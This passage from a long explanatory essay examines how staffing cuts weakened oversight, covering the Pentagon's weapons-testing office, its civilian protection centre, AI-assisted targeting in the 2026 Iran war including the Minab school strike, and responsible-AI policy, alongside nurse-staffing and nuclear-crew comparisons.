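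Nearly everyone agrees that California's hospitals hired more nurses, but it is less certain that patients benefited. Linda Aiken and colleagues surveyed nurses in three states and estimated in 2010 that, with California's ratios, hospitals would have had 14% fewer deaths after surgery in New Jersey and 11% fewer in Pennsylvania. That estimate relies on comparing different hospitals at one time. Andrew Cook and colleagues followed California's hospitals through the change and reported in 2012 that those with the fewest nurses added staff. They found no improvement in the two measures of patient safety they examined, bedsores and deaths from treatable complications. Both measures are noisy, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

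Hospital managers also complain that a fixed ratio provides the same staffing for a patient recovering from a minor operation as for one who needs attention every ten minutes, unless the hospital adds nurses above the minimum. California requires hospitals to adjust for how sick their patients are, but that requirement is much harder to enforce than the ratio. Managers also say that hospitals pay for nurses by cutting porters and assistants, whose work the nurses then have to do. Both are real risks, and the second resembles the exempted cases in the invented review office.

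### When counting people isn't enough

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant had its licensed crew, so a roster check would not have revealed the problem, and the NRC had to consider more than staffing numbers. The first of the plant's two reactors to restart was shut for about two years. This is probably the best evidence that nuclear oversight can stop a reactor over its operators' conduct.

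Qualifications matter at least as much as numbers. *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) linked rosters to patient records in three English hospitals. Each extra 12-hour shift by a registered nurse on the permanent staff was associated with about 10% lower odds of a patient dying. There was no such link for support workers or agency nurses, and a senior nurse had roughly twice the effect of a junior one. A hospital that met its ratio by hiring agency staff might therefore gain very little. The NRC's licence addresses this by making the examination part of the minimum, though the examination would be easier to relax quietly than the number of operators.

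A staffing minimum also requires somebody willing to stop the work when it isn't met. Korean law requires hospitals to have two nurses for every five patients, but only 63% of the larger hospitals complied in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*. The study includes surgical patients from the other hospitals, so those hospitals clearly stayed open. Closing a hospital that is short of nurses would hurt the patients the rule protects, so a government can rarely do it. A reactor's owner can buy electricity elsewhere, which makes a shutdown much easier to order. For hospitals, a limit on new admissions or planned operations would be a more credible threat than closure.

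A fixed minimum works best where the hardest task is known in advance, as it is for a reactor crew that must be able to handle an emergency at any moment. Where the load changes quickly, as in a control tower or for remote staff watching several driverless cars, the rule has to limit how much each person handles. Someone other than the person doing the work also has to decide when to add help, because that person may not ask for it, as happened when the controller at Reagan National knew how busy he was but convinced himself not to ask.

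## The Pentagon's weapons-testing office after the 2025 staff cut

The law requires the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to have "sufficient professional staff" but sets no minimum number, unlike federal rules for nuclear plants, which specify how many licensed operators a plant needs. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by at least half but left its legal duties unchanged. The office is therefore a good test of what a statutory office can still do after such a large cut.

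The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E. In an *operational test*, typical troops use a weapon in the field under realistic combat conditions. The armed services run these tests. DOT&E reviews their plans, can send observers and writes its own assessment of the results.

### The report that production has to wait for

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after the Senate voted 91 to 5 for it. Accounts differ on which weapons prompted the decision. A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat who opposes the cut, mentions M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* points to the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. The Army was far into developing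 the Bradley before it had a full test programme, and the vehicle couldn't meet its requirements for weight, water crossing or troop capacity.

The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* protects the office mainly from the officials who buy weapons. The director and staff are independent of those officials, and the director can take a concern straight to the defence secretary without anyone's approval. The director may also see any department record the work requires. The director must send a report to Congress and the secretary at the same time by the end of each January. The services can add comments but can't delay it. Congress once set an expiry date for this report, extended the date twice and removed it in 2021. The president can dismiss the director but must tell Congress why.

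The strongest protection is in a separate law, the U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*. The Pentagon usually buys a major weapon in small batches at first, a stage called *low-rate initial production*. It can't decide to move beyond this stage until Congress's defence committees have received the director's report on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director must also approve the test plan in writing before testing starts. Computer simulation alone doesn't count as a test.

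That rule is fail-closed but narrow. Production has to wait for a report, but the report doesn't have to be favourable, so the Pentagon can go on to buy hundreds of a weapon that the director considers unsuitable. The Pentagon can also put a weapon into use earlier, in which case the director only has to report as soon as practicable. Staff cuts needn't delay production, because a smaller office can meet the requirement with a less detailed report.

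### Hegseth's memo

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The memo limited the office to 30 civilians, at most one of them a senior executive, and 15 military staff. Within seven days, civilians above that limit would get layoff notices and all contractor support would end. After 60 days, the office could ask for some contractor support back, subject to review by the deputy secretary. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

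Salaries can account for only a small part of that sum. Cutting 96 civilian posts, the highest available count, would save $24 million a year even at a generous $250,000 per post. Most of the rest would have to come from contracts. Congress had provided nearly $350 million for operational testing that year, according to DefenseScoop, and the office spent much of its money on outside experts, including the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the contract staff at 100 to 200 people. The office therefore stood to lose far more expertise than the civilian job cuts alone would remove.

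Under the memo, the office had to drop any "non-statutory or redundant functions". The law requires the director to monitor and review all operational testing in the department, so it's hard to say which functions are non-statutory, though some probably were. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021 and a strong critic of the cut, told the magazine that the office had taken on "unstated functions", such as promoting new testing methods, because the services lacked the people to do this work.

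Hegseth gave efficiency as the reason for the cut, but anonymous sources quoted in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) said DOT&E's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the proposed missile defence system, at least partly triggered it. If they were right, the cut was partly retaliation, and a better estimate of its effects would not have prevented it.

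### How many people the office lost

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, lists the office's authorised civilian positions before and after the memo:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
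| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other sources start from different totals. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff before the cut, 82 civilians and 12 military. That fits GAO's 89 civilian positions if seven were vacant. Warren's letter cites GAO for a much higher figure, 126 authorised civilian positions. The extra 37 may have been long-standing vacancies. They may instead have been posts that belonged to the military services, because Hegseth sent the services' civilians at the office back to them. Both explanations are guesses.

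The memo cut total staff by 52% and civilian positions by 66% or 76%, depending on the count. Some press reports gave the new total as 46 because they counted the senior executive separately from the 30 civilians. The number of military staff allowed rose from 12 to 15.

The office had recovered to 45 civilian positions by January 2026, 50% more than the memo allowed. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* dates the recovery to September 2025. It also reports that the office sent six rounds of layoff notices between June and October, before a stopgap funding law paused layoffs across the government in November. The new positions went mostly to space and cyber work. The land warfare team, once the largest, still had only five of its 19 positions.

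### A shorter list

DOT&E's list of the programmes it oversees had between 237 and 266 entries in every fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then shrank from 265 to 173 in 2025. According to an October letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the Pentagon told Warren on August 5 that the list had 251 programmes, and two days later DOT&E published a list that left out 94 of them. That would leave 157, so GAO's count of 173 may include some later additions.

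Because DOT&E dropped programmes from its oversight list, the workload per civilian position rose less than it would have from the staff cut alone. The old list had about three programmes for each position (265 ÷ 89). In January 2026 the figure was 3.8 (173 ÷ 45), a rise of 29%, and with the old list it would have been 5.9. This resembles the hypothetical review office that declared 700 of its daily cases low-risk, except that GAO found ordinary reasons for some of the removals, such as completed tests, cancellations and mergers. In other cases DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

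Some of the removals are hard to explain as routine. The office dropped the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to replace part of the Black Hawk helicopter fleet, while the Army was trying to speed up the programme before testing was complete. It also dropped several missile-warning programmes that could become part of Golden Dome. Warren's office estimated that the new weapon systems removed from the list were worth at least $74.5 billion.

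The programmes that stayed on the list got less attention. DOT&E's *action officers*, who each follow specific programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Defense News reports a particular gap in electronic warfare. The Institute for Defense Analyses managed the Pentagon's raw test data, so when work on its contract stopped, the office had trouble accessing the data for about two months. The office also lost some of the secure rooms that staff need for classified work.

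Hegseth's memo eliminated the office's deputy director posts. The deputies had been senior executives with roughly the standing of a two-star general, which helped when they had to tell a service that its test plan was inadequate. The office gave their work to action officers who supervised no one. Its current director told GAO that he wanted to create senior supervisory positions for them.

GAO did find that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it didn't identify any weapon that had reached troops with a defect the office missed. But it describes a risk that weapons will arrive with "undocumented" shortfalls, and a lack of documented cases is weak evidence against that.

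### The faster route

Only major programmes automatically require DOT&E to approve the test plan and to report before full production. That requirement doesn't cover the *middle tier of acquisition*, a faster way of buying weapons that skips many of the usual steps. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programmes, but according to GAO, its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 in February 2026. That figure is for a single date, so it can't be used to measure how far the staff cut reduced coverage.

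Action officers worried that the services could choose the faster route to avoid operational tests. The services also have a legitimate reason to choose it, which is to get new weapons sooner. The director can bring such a programme under the duty to report by designating it a major one. But each designation adds work for an understaffed office, and the defence secretary is unlikely to welcome it. In November 2025 Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons and said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

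Congress then created an alternative testing pathway in its defence authorisation act of December 2025. The pathway covers new software programmes, some related hardware, and anything else the secretary designates. Programmes on it need neither the usual test plan nor the initial operational test. DOT&E gets unrestricted access to their raw test data and must keep assessing it, but it can't require a particular test or make tests wait for its approval. An AI system that the Pentagon buys as software would presumably use this pathway.

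There is a good case for the change, because developers may update software every few weeks. One large test before production is therefore little guide to the version troops will be using a year later, and continuous data may well reveal more. But the old rule required a test before production, while the new one is fail-open because it depends on analysts noticing a problem in the data and persuading somebody to act on it. The new rule also probably needs more analysts than the old one, and Congress introduced it seven months after Hegseth had cut the office's analysts.

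### Whether a second opinion makes weapons safer

The Pentagon argued that DOT&E repeated work the services already did. It said the cut would return the office to the role Congress intended and show more trust in the services. The services do have large testing organisations of their own, and for that reason a former senior defence official told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*) that the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe. The official thought a change in testing standards would be more serious and saw no sign of one, but seven months later the new pathway changed the standards for software.

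Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had also run weapons buying for the whole Pentagon, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but burdensome, that its scope had grown, and that "scaling it back might make some sense". Zacharias thought the office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under President Biden, said the services' testers might lack the influence to get a problem fixed. He thought DOT&E kept them honest because it could report their shortcuts to Congress.

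Each side's examples do little to settle the dispute. The magazine cites the KC-46 refuelling aircraft, whose camera system needed a substantial redesign, as the kind of failure DOT&E is supposed to prevent, but that problem arose while the office had its full staff. Warren wrote in a 2025 letter that the office found faults in the mine-resistant vehicles used in Afghanistan, that the faults were then fixed, and that more than 2,000 service members survived as a result. The vehicles themselves probably account for more of that number than the tests do. The services' critics can fairly say that a second opinion costs little compared with a failed weapon, and that nobody inside a programme has much reason to ask for one.

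LaPlante's argument also depends on people reading the reports. He said the office publishes its annual report, the press covers it and Congress pays attention. But by July 31, 2026, all the unclassified annual reports were gone from the office's website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the protest from Warren and Representative Donald Norcross. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version but doesn't clearly require anyone to put it online, so the office had been posting it partly out of habit. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies of the reports and oversight lists in its own archive.

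### Laws against careless cuts

Two federal laws are meant to protect oversight by requiring officials to explain a cut before they make it. One, which covers the Pentagon's entire civilian workforce, bars the defence secretary from reducing it without an appropriate analysis of the effects on matters such as workload and readiness.

The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly 10% of the total. Cuts that year also threatened its civilian protection centre. In summer 2026 GAO found that the department had not assessed the effects of eliminating the positions and had no plan to, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. The Pentagon replied that it was evaluating the findings.

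DOT&E's case looks similar. Hegseth cited a "comprehensive internal review", and the Pentagon later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had been involved. But Warren's 2026 letter says that by May the Pentagon still hadn't given Congress any analysis to justify the cut, so outsiders can't tell whether the review was thorough.

No one can enforce the law in time. GAO can report that an analysis is missing, but it can't suspend a layoff, and it found the problem after the staff had left. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, has told agencies that GAO's views are "not binding". A stronger law would make the layoffs invalid until Congress had received the analysis.

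The second law protects inspectors general, who investigate waste and wrongdoing inside federal agencies. Before dismissing one, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to that dismissal. In January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Trump dismissed 15 of the 25 Senate-confirmed inspectors general then serving. In September a federal judge called the breach of the law "obvious", according to *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the administration.

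The judge found that the president had broken the rule but did not give the inspectors general their jobs back, partly because the president could have given proper notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. By October 21, 2025, 28 inspector general posts that need Senate confirmation were vacant.

A notice rule gives Congress a month to object but can't keep anyone in office against a president's wishes, so its effect depends on how strongly Congress objects. When President Reagan dismissed all the presidentially appointed inspectors general in 1981, members of both parties protested and he reappointed five of them. CBPP saw almost no pushback in 2025.

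The testing office's director has a weaker version of this protection, because the president must tell Congress the reasons for a removal but need not give advance notice. Even that requirement seems not to have mattered in May 2025, when the office had only an acting director, Raymond O'Toole. Hegseth replaced him with Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in the same memo that cut the staff.

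### What Congress has tried to repair

The December 2025 act that created the new software pathway also has provisions meant to protect DOT&E. The secretary must now request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and must make sure it can afford help from research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. But the act doesn't define "enough", and the secretary who ordered the cut also prepares the request. Warren argues in her letter that GAO's findings show the Pentagon isn't meeting these requirements.

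Congress was more specific about seven testing programmes, including those for cyber assessments and for making aircraft harder to shoot down. The U.S. Code now bars the secretary from closing, merging, moving or weakening any of them before September 30, 2027. The secretary can waive this only through DOT&E's director, after sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days. This is a better design than a general duty to analyse, because anyone can see whether a named programme still exists and whether Congress received a plan. However, the president can dismiss the director, through whom any waiver must go.

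The act also requires the director to assess the command system for homeland missile defence in the annual report. This requirement appears to cover a central part of Golden Dome, so Congress has ordered some of the scrutiny that may have provoked the cut. Proposed testing duties for autonomous weapons would give the office more work.

Giving the office duties doesn't guarantee that it will carry them out. Congress gave it 60 days after the 2026 spending law to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. Defense News says the office had not done so by May 2026. A month later, the office was still analysing its workforce and workload.

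GAO made no formal recommendations but asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly cover the faster programmes, whether the director has enough say over staffing and senior posts, and whether the Pentagon should own its test data instead of relying on a contractor's system. The version of the House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that the armed services committee approved in June has sections on the office's deputy directors and on a repository for test data. The committee released the bill's final text on December 8, according to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

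The 2027 fiscal year began on October 1, but in mid-November the Senate's defence spending bill was still a committee draft. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion in total. The $300 million a year that Hegseth expected to save equals about two and a half hours of defence spending at that rate.

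## The civilian protection centre and AI-assisted targeting

Hegseth cut the weapons-testing office with a signed memo, which gave Congress something definite to object to. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence lost more than three-quarters of its staff in the same year, but nobody announced a decision to cut the centre. It still exists, as the law requires, with a staff of nine.

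Staff at the centre and in the regional commands helped check whether a proposed target was military and how many civilians were nearby. Their numbers fell just as new software made it much quicker to choose targets and plan strikes. On the first day of the war with Iran, in February 2026, a missile that was almost certainly American hit a primary school.

### The action plan and the two laws

In August 2021 an American missile strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, apologised, and a year later the Pentagon issued a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). The objectives included setting up the centre, standardising records of civilian harm, reducing mistaken identification of targets and hiring dedicated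 staff. Most of the actions were due by September 2023 and all by September 2025.

The plan was meant to help the Pentagon carry out two legal duties in Title 10 of the U.S. Code. A note to section 134, which Congress added in its defence act for 2019, requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. Among other things, the policy must give the public a way to report casualties and make sure that commands learn from past mistakes. The Pentagon issued the policy in December 2023. Section 184, from the defence act for 2023, requires the secretary to operate the centre and lists nine purposes for it.

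### What the staff did before a strike

Almost 200 people worked on the programme at its height. Some worked at the centre, near the Pentagon, and others alongside the officers planning strikes. They studied where people in an area live, work and travel, which planners call the civilian environment. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes staff watching who went in and out of a building to work out whether it was a military headquarters or a school. Staff also considered whether a smaller bomb would be enough.

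For a large campaign, this work would start months ahead. Former staff told ProPublica that they would have mapped the civilian environment in Iran and updated the *no-strike list*, which names off-limits places such as schools and hospitals. Some staff acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. After a strike, staff helped assess reports of civilian deaths and turn the lessons into training.

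Intelligence analysts, military lawyers and others also check targets. Critics of the programme argued that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, but the Kabul strike had passed through those procedures. They also argued that more oversight could make commanders hesitate, which is a reasonable worry about any extra layer of review.

The programme's staff were advisers, so a commander could order a strike without them. That made the check fail-open, and strikes continued after most of the staff had gone.

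### Decline without a decision

The inspector general's evaluation ran from October 2024 to September 2025, covering the programme before and during its decline. By February 2025 the Pentagon had "mostly completed" seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, though an appendix lists only six as mostly complete. The "mostly completed" label is generous, because an objective qualified if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete, and an action could count as mostly complete if more than half of the organisations responsible were only on track.

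The programme already had serious faults. Officials from 14 parts of the Pentagon said they had trouble hiring and training qualified people. The steering committee didn't settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, in the last year of the plan, and its system for tracking progress was unreliable. The Army was building a database for records of civilian harm, but users who tested it found it unusable. In March 2024, GAO recommended that the Pentagon set measurable goals for the programme, but the Pentagon refused. Without such goals, supporters had little hard evidence to offer when new leaders asked what the programme had achieved.

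According to the Daily Herald, an order for the new administration's first day told officials to submit plans for the centre's "disestablishment". In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each sent Hegseth proposals to abolish the centre or shrink it drastically. The Army also wanted to scrap the action plan and the policy on civilian casualties.

On May 29, 2025, two days after Hegseth's memo on the testing office, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal section 184. Asking for repeal was the proper way to end the duty, and it shows that officials knew the duty still applied. In June the Pentagon's budget estimates cut the programme's funding and eliminated posts. These estimates were the closest thing to a public decision on the February proposals, since Hegseth still hadn't announced one by April 2026.

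The steering committee had met seven times in two years, but by September 2025 it had not met since December 2024. One command had largely shed its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025, and an official at another said the command didn't want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. The Army stopped funding instructors for red-team training and the database, which was due to enter use in October 2025 and which the centre needed for three of its nine legal purposes.

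Each of these choices was fairly sensible for the official who made it, since few managers want to hire for an office that may close. Together they had much the same effect as an order to close the office, but Congress and the courts had no order to challenge. A rule keeping funding and staffing at their approved levels until the secretary signs a decision would at least have required someone to take responsibility.

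### The Pentagon's replies

The inspector general recommended that the Pentagon draw up a plan for complying with both laws, including the people and tools it would need. Elbridge Colby, the policy chief, replied in December 2025 that the plan was unnecessary. He argued that the department met the first duty because it had appointed the senior official, and the second because the centre still had "dedicated full-time staff". A review of the centre was due to finish in January 2026, and a review of the wider policy by the end of the year.

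The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, also said the department was still meeting its legal requirements. It disputed the criticism of the steering committee, saying it had checked the progress that commands reported. The inspector general couldn't verify this because officials had refused access to the tracking system.

The DoD Office of Inspector General rejected Colby's argument because the law requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy as well as hold the title. It marked the recommendation unresolved, but concluded only that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy, a weaker finding than that it had broken the law. The dispute over the centre is about how much work an office must do before the secretary can be said to "operate" it. Congress listed the centre's purposes, but the Pentagon still claimed compliance when the centre had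 nine people and no database.

An inspector general can't order the Pentagon to hire anyone. Members of Congress have mostly written letters and asked questions. ProPublica reported that Representative Adam Smith told the Army secretary at a hearing in May 2026, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm."

### The staff who remained

The best figures for the centre come from its annual report for 2025, which the Pentagon had not released when The Intercept described it in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Leaked memos in ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) give higher starting figures for Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

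| Part of the programme | Staff before the cuts | Staff after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre | 40 in January 2025 | 9 by the end of 2025 | The Intercept, from the centre's report |
| Central Command | 10 | 1 | The Intercept, citing the command's chief |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 | ProPublica, from memos and officials |
| Whole programme | Almost 200 | About 24, some part-time | ProPublica, from officials |
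| Whole programme | More than 150 | About 24 | Fadel and Bowman |

One of the two starting figures for Central Command may count people in post and the other approved positions, though that is a guess. The number during the war is also uncertain. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that the command had refilled "a handful" of posts to help with the Iran campaign, and an official quoted by WHYY put the command's cut at two-thirds.

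Senior commanders had advised against the cuts. In early 2025 Hegseth asked them to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut, which kept the most of the programme. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme. Central Command's leaders argued for keeping all 16 of their staff and said they needed at least nine. They warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

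The commanders' support is probably the best available evidence that the advisers were useful. People often defend their own staff, but the programme was supposedly slowing these commanders down, and they could easily have agreed with Hegseth, who had complained for years that lawyers and bureaucrats tied soldiers' hands. Their support did not save the advisers, because the commanders could only recommend keeping them.

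In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, 35% of its former size, and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. This would be almost exactly the 65% cut that most commanders had chosen more than a year earlier. Fadel and Bowman reported on August 31 that Hegseth had not signed the proposal. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters in September without an American delegation, although the United States had helped found the group.

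### An assistant that writes assessments

As the centre shrank, it built a prototype AI assistant that helps military staff analyse data on the civilian environment. In an Army training exercise, the assistant cut the time to produce a civilian assessment by 97%. Several other Army units have asked to use it.

With the tool, nine people working 33 times as fast could write as many assessments as about 300 people without it. That would more than make up for the lost staff if writing assessments were the whole job. But the 33-fold figure comes from the centre's own account of one exercise and measures only speed. A fast assessment based on old data could be worse than none if it makes planners more confident.

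The remaining staff also had trouble getting access. A defence official told The Intercept that the centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes from the 2025 campaign in Yemen. Software can produce warnings faster, but someone still has to get them to a commander who is willing to read them.

### Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and helps officers choose targets and weapons. It grew out of Project Maven, which used AI to sort through drone and satellite footage. Staff can now plan a strike by clicking and dragging, in minutes rather than hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

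AI-assisted targeting also requires fewer staff. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that an Army corps using Maven could match a targeting operation from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison depends on which tasks count as targeting, and matching the number of targets doesn't show that the 20 people check them as carefully. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, notes that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested.

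According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the system's rate fell below 30%. AI has improved so much since then that these figures are weak evidence of how accurate the system in use in 2026 is.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 by the end of the first month.

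A command can use the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that the time left to review each one was "exceedingly small". Feldstein was not involved in the campaign, and the Pentagon may have checked many of the first day's targets long before the war.

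Even checks made in advance take staff time. Suppose a command has 60 working days to review 1,000 targets, and each adviser has six usable hours a day. Ten advisers can give each target 3.6 hours, but one adviser can give it only about 22 minutes. If the list grows to 13,000, even ten advisers have less than 17 minutes for each. The pace in Iran, with so few advisers left, suggests that Central Command did not tie the size of its target list to the number of targets its advisers could review.

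### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood a few yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent. The Associated Press (2026) found in July that there was still no final accounting.

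American responsibility is close to certain, although President Trump at first blamed Iran. A video showed a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. The New York Times reported in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that, according to officials, the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that the Minab allegation "correlated with a U.S. strike". The government had not formally accepted blame by summer.

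Outdated intelligence reportedly caused the strike on the school, although the Pentagon hasn't confirmed this publicly. The building had once been part of the base, but maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013. The target data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against newer imagery or other data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but it's unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images.

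A letter from Senator Kaine's office cites reports that an analyst questioned the data as early as 2019 but that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. Wes Bryant, a former senior analyst at the civilian protection centre, told The Intercept (2026) that the first images of a possible target are "just the start" of the work. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards.

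### Whether AI or the staff cuts contributed

Nobody has shown publicly that AI caused the strike. Maven was used in the campaign, but that doesn't establish that it selected the school. O'Connor cites media reports in which officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but Semafor's sources blamed people. Investigators examined whether AI models or other software were at fault, and the Pentagon hasn't published their conclusion.

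If the target data were wrong before they reached Maven, better image recognition might not have helped. A system that relies on its database can quickly carry an old mistake into a strike plan, leaving planners little time to notice it. The same mistake is possible without AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with a 2015 strike on a hospital in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

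A link to the staff cuts is plausible but unproven. Updating the no-strike list and studying who used a building might have revealed a school, and Central Command had warned that cuts would make misidentification more likely. But current and former staff told ProPublica it was impossible to know whether a larger team would have prevented the deaths. Fadel and Bowman say only that there "could be a connection".

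The timing of the error is the best reason to doubt that a full team would have caught it. If an analyst raised concerns in 2019, the bad data survived for years before the cuts, including while the programme was growing. But the programme was still new then, and staff would have had more reason to examine targets in Iran closely once a campaign there became likely.

The cuts have had a clearer effect on investigations after the strikes. Officials told The Intercept that the centre's remaining staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab. Cooper said in May that Central Command had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and had one active civilian casualty investigation after using 13,629 munitions. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran, though some were probably Israeli strikes. The abandoned database might have helped, but the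 Army never got it to work.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", regardless of who or what made the decision. In April, an independent investigator gave Central Command findings on Minab, which the Pentagon hadn't released by November 26.

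## Pentagon policy on responsible AI and autonomous weapons

Unlike the testing office and the civilian protection centre, which Congress had written into law, the Pentagon's main rules on AI are policies that its leaders can rewrite without a vote in Congress. In 2026 Hegseth changed what the department means by "responsible AI", and President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons. The department also tried to make Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, drop two limits on military use from its contract terms.

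### The responsible AI plan

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under these principles, AI systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A 2022 plan divided the work of applying the principles into 64 "lines of effort" to produce the tools, processes and resources needed at each stage of an AI project. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reviews progress on that work.

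The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer writes the guidance and oversees the plan. The armed services and defence agencies carry out the plan and must find the people and money themselves. One of the first tasks they finished was appointing someone to lead the other tasks.

According to the plan, troops would be more willing to rely on systems they trusted, which would speed up the use of AI. That's plausible, but it means the plan was designed to help AI projects along. It doesn't appear to require any service to stop using a system because a task is unfinished, so it is fail-open.

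In February 2026 officials counted 378 uses of AI across the Pentagon, including software that recognises targets. That month the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That is 126 uses per person, compared with about 38 if every post were filled. The office isn't supposed to check each use itself, so the ratio mainly shows how few people are available to write guidance and answer questions.

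A coordinating council is supposed to settle problems that affect several parts of the department, but GAO found that it has no charter and did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. The steering committee for the civilian harm plan also stopped meeting in December 2024. Both gaps began just before a change of administration, so uncertainty about what the new leaders wanted may explain them just as well as a lack of staff. GAO recommended that the AI officer define the council's roles and how often it meets, and address the staffing shortage.

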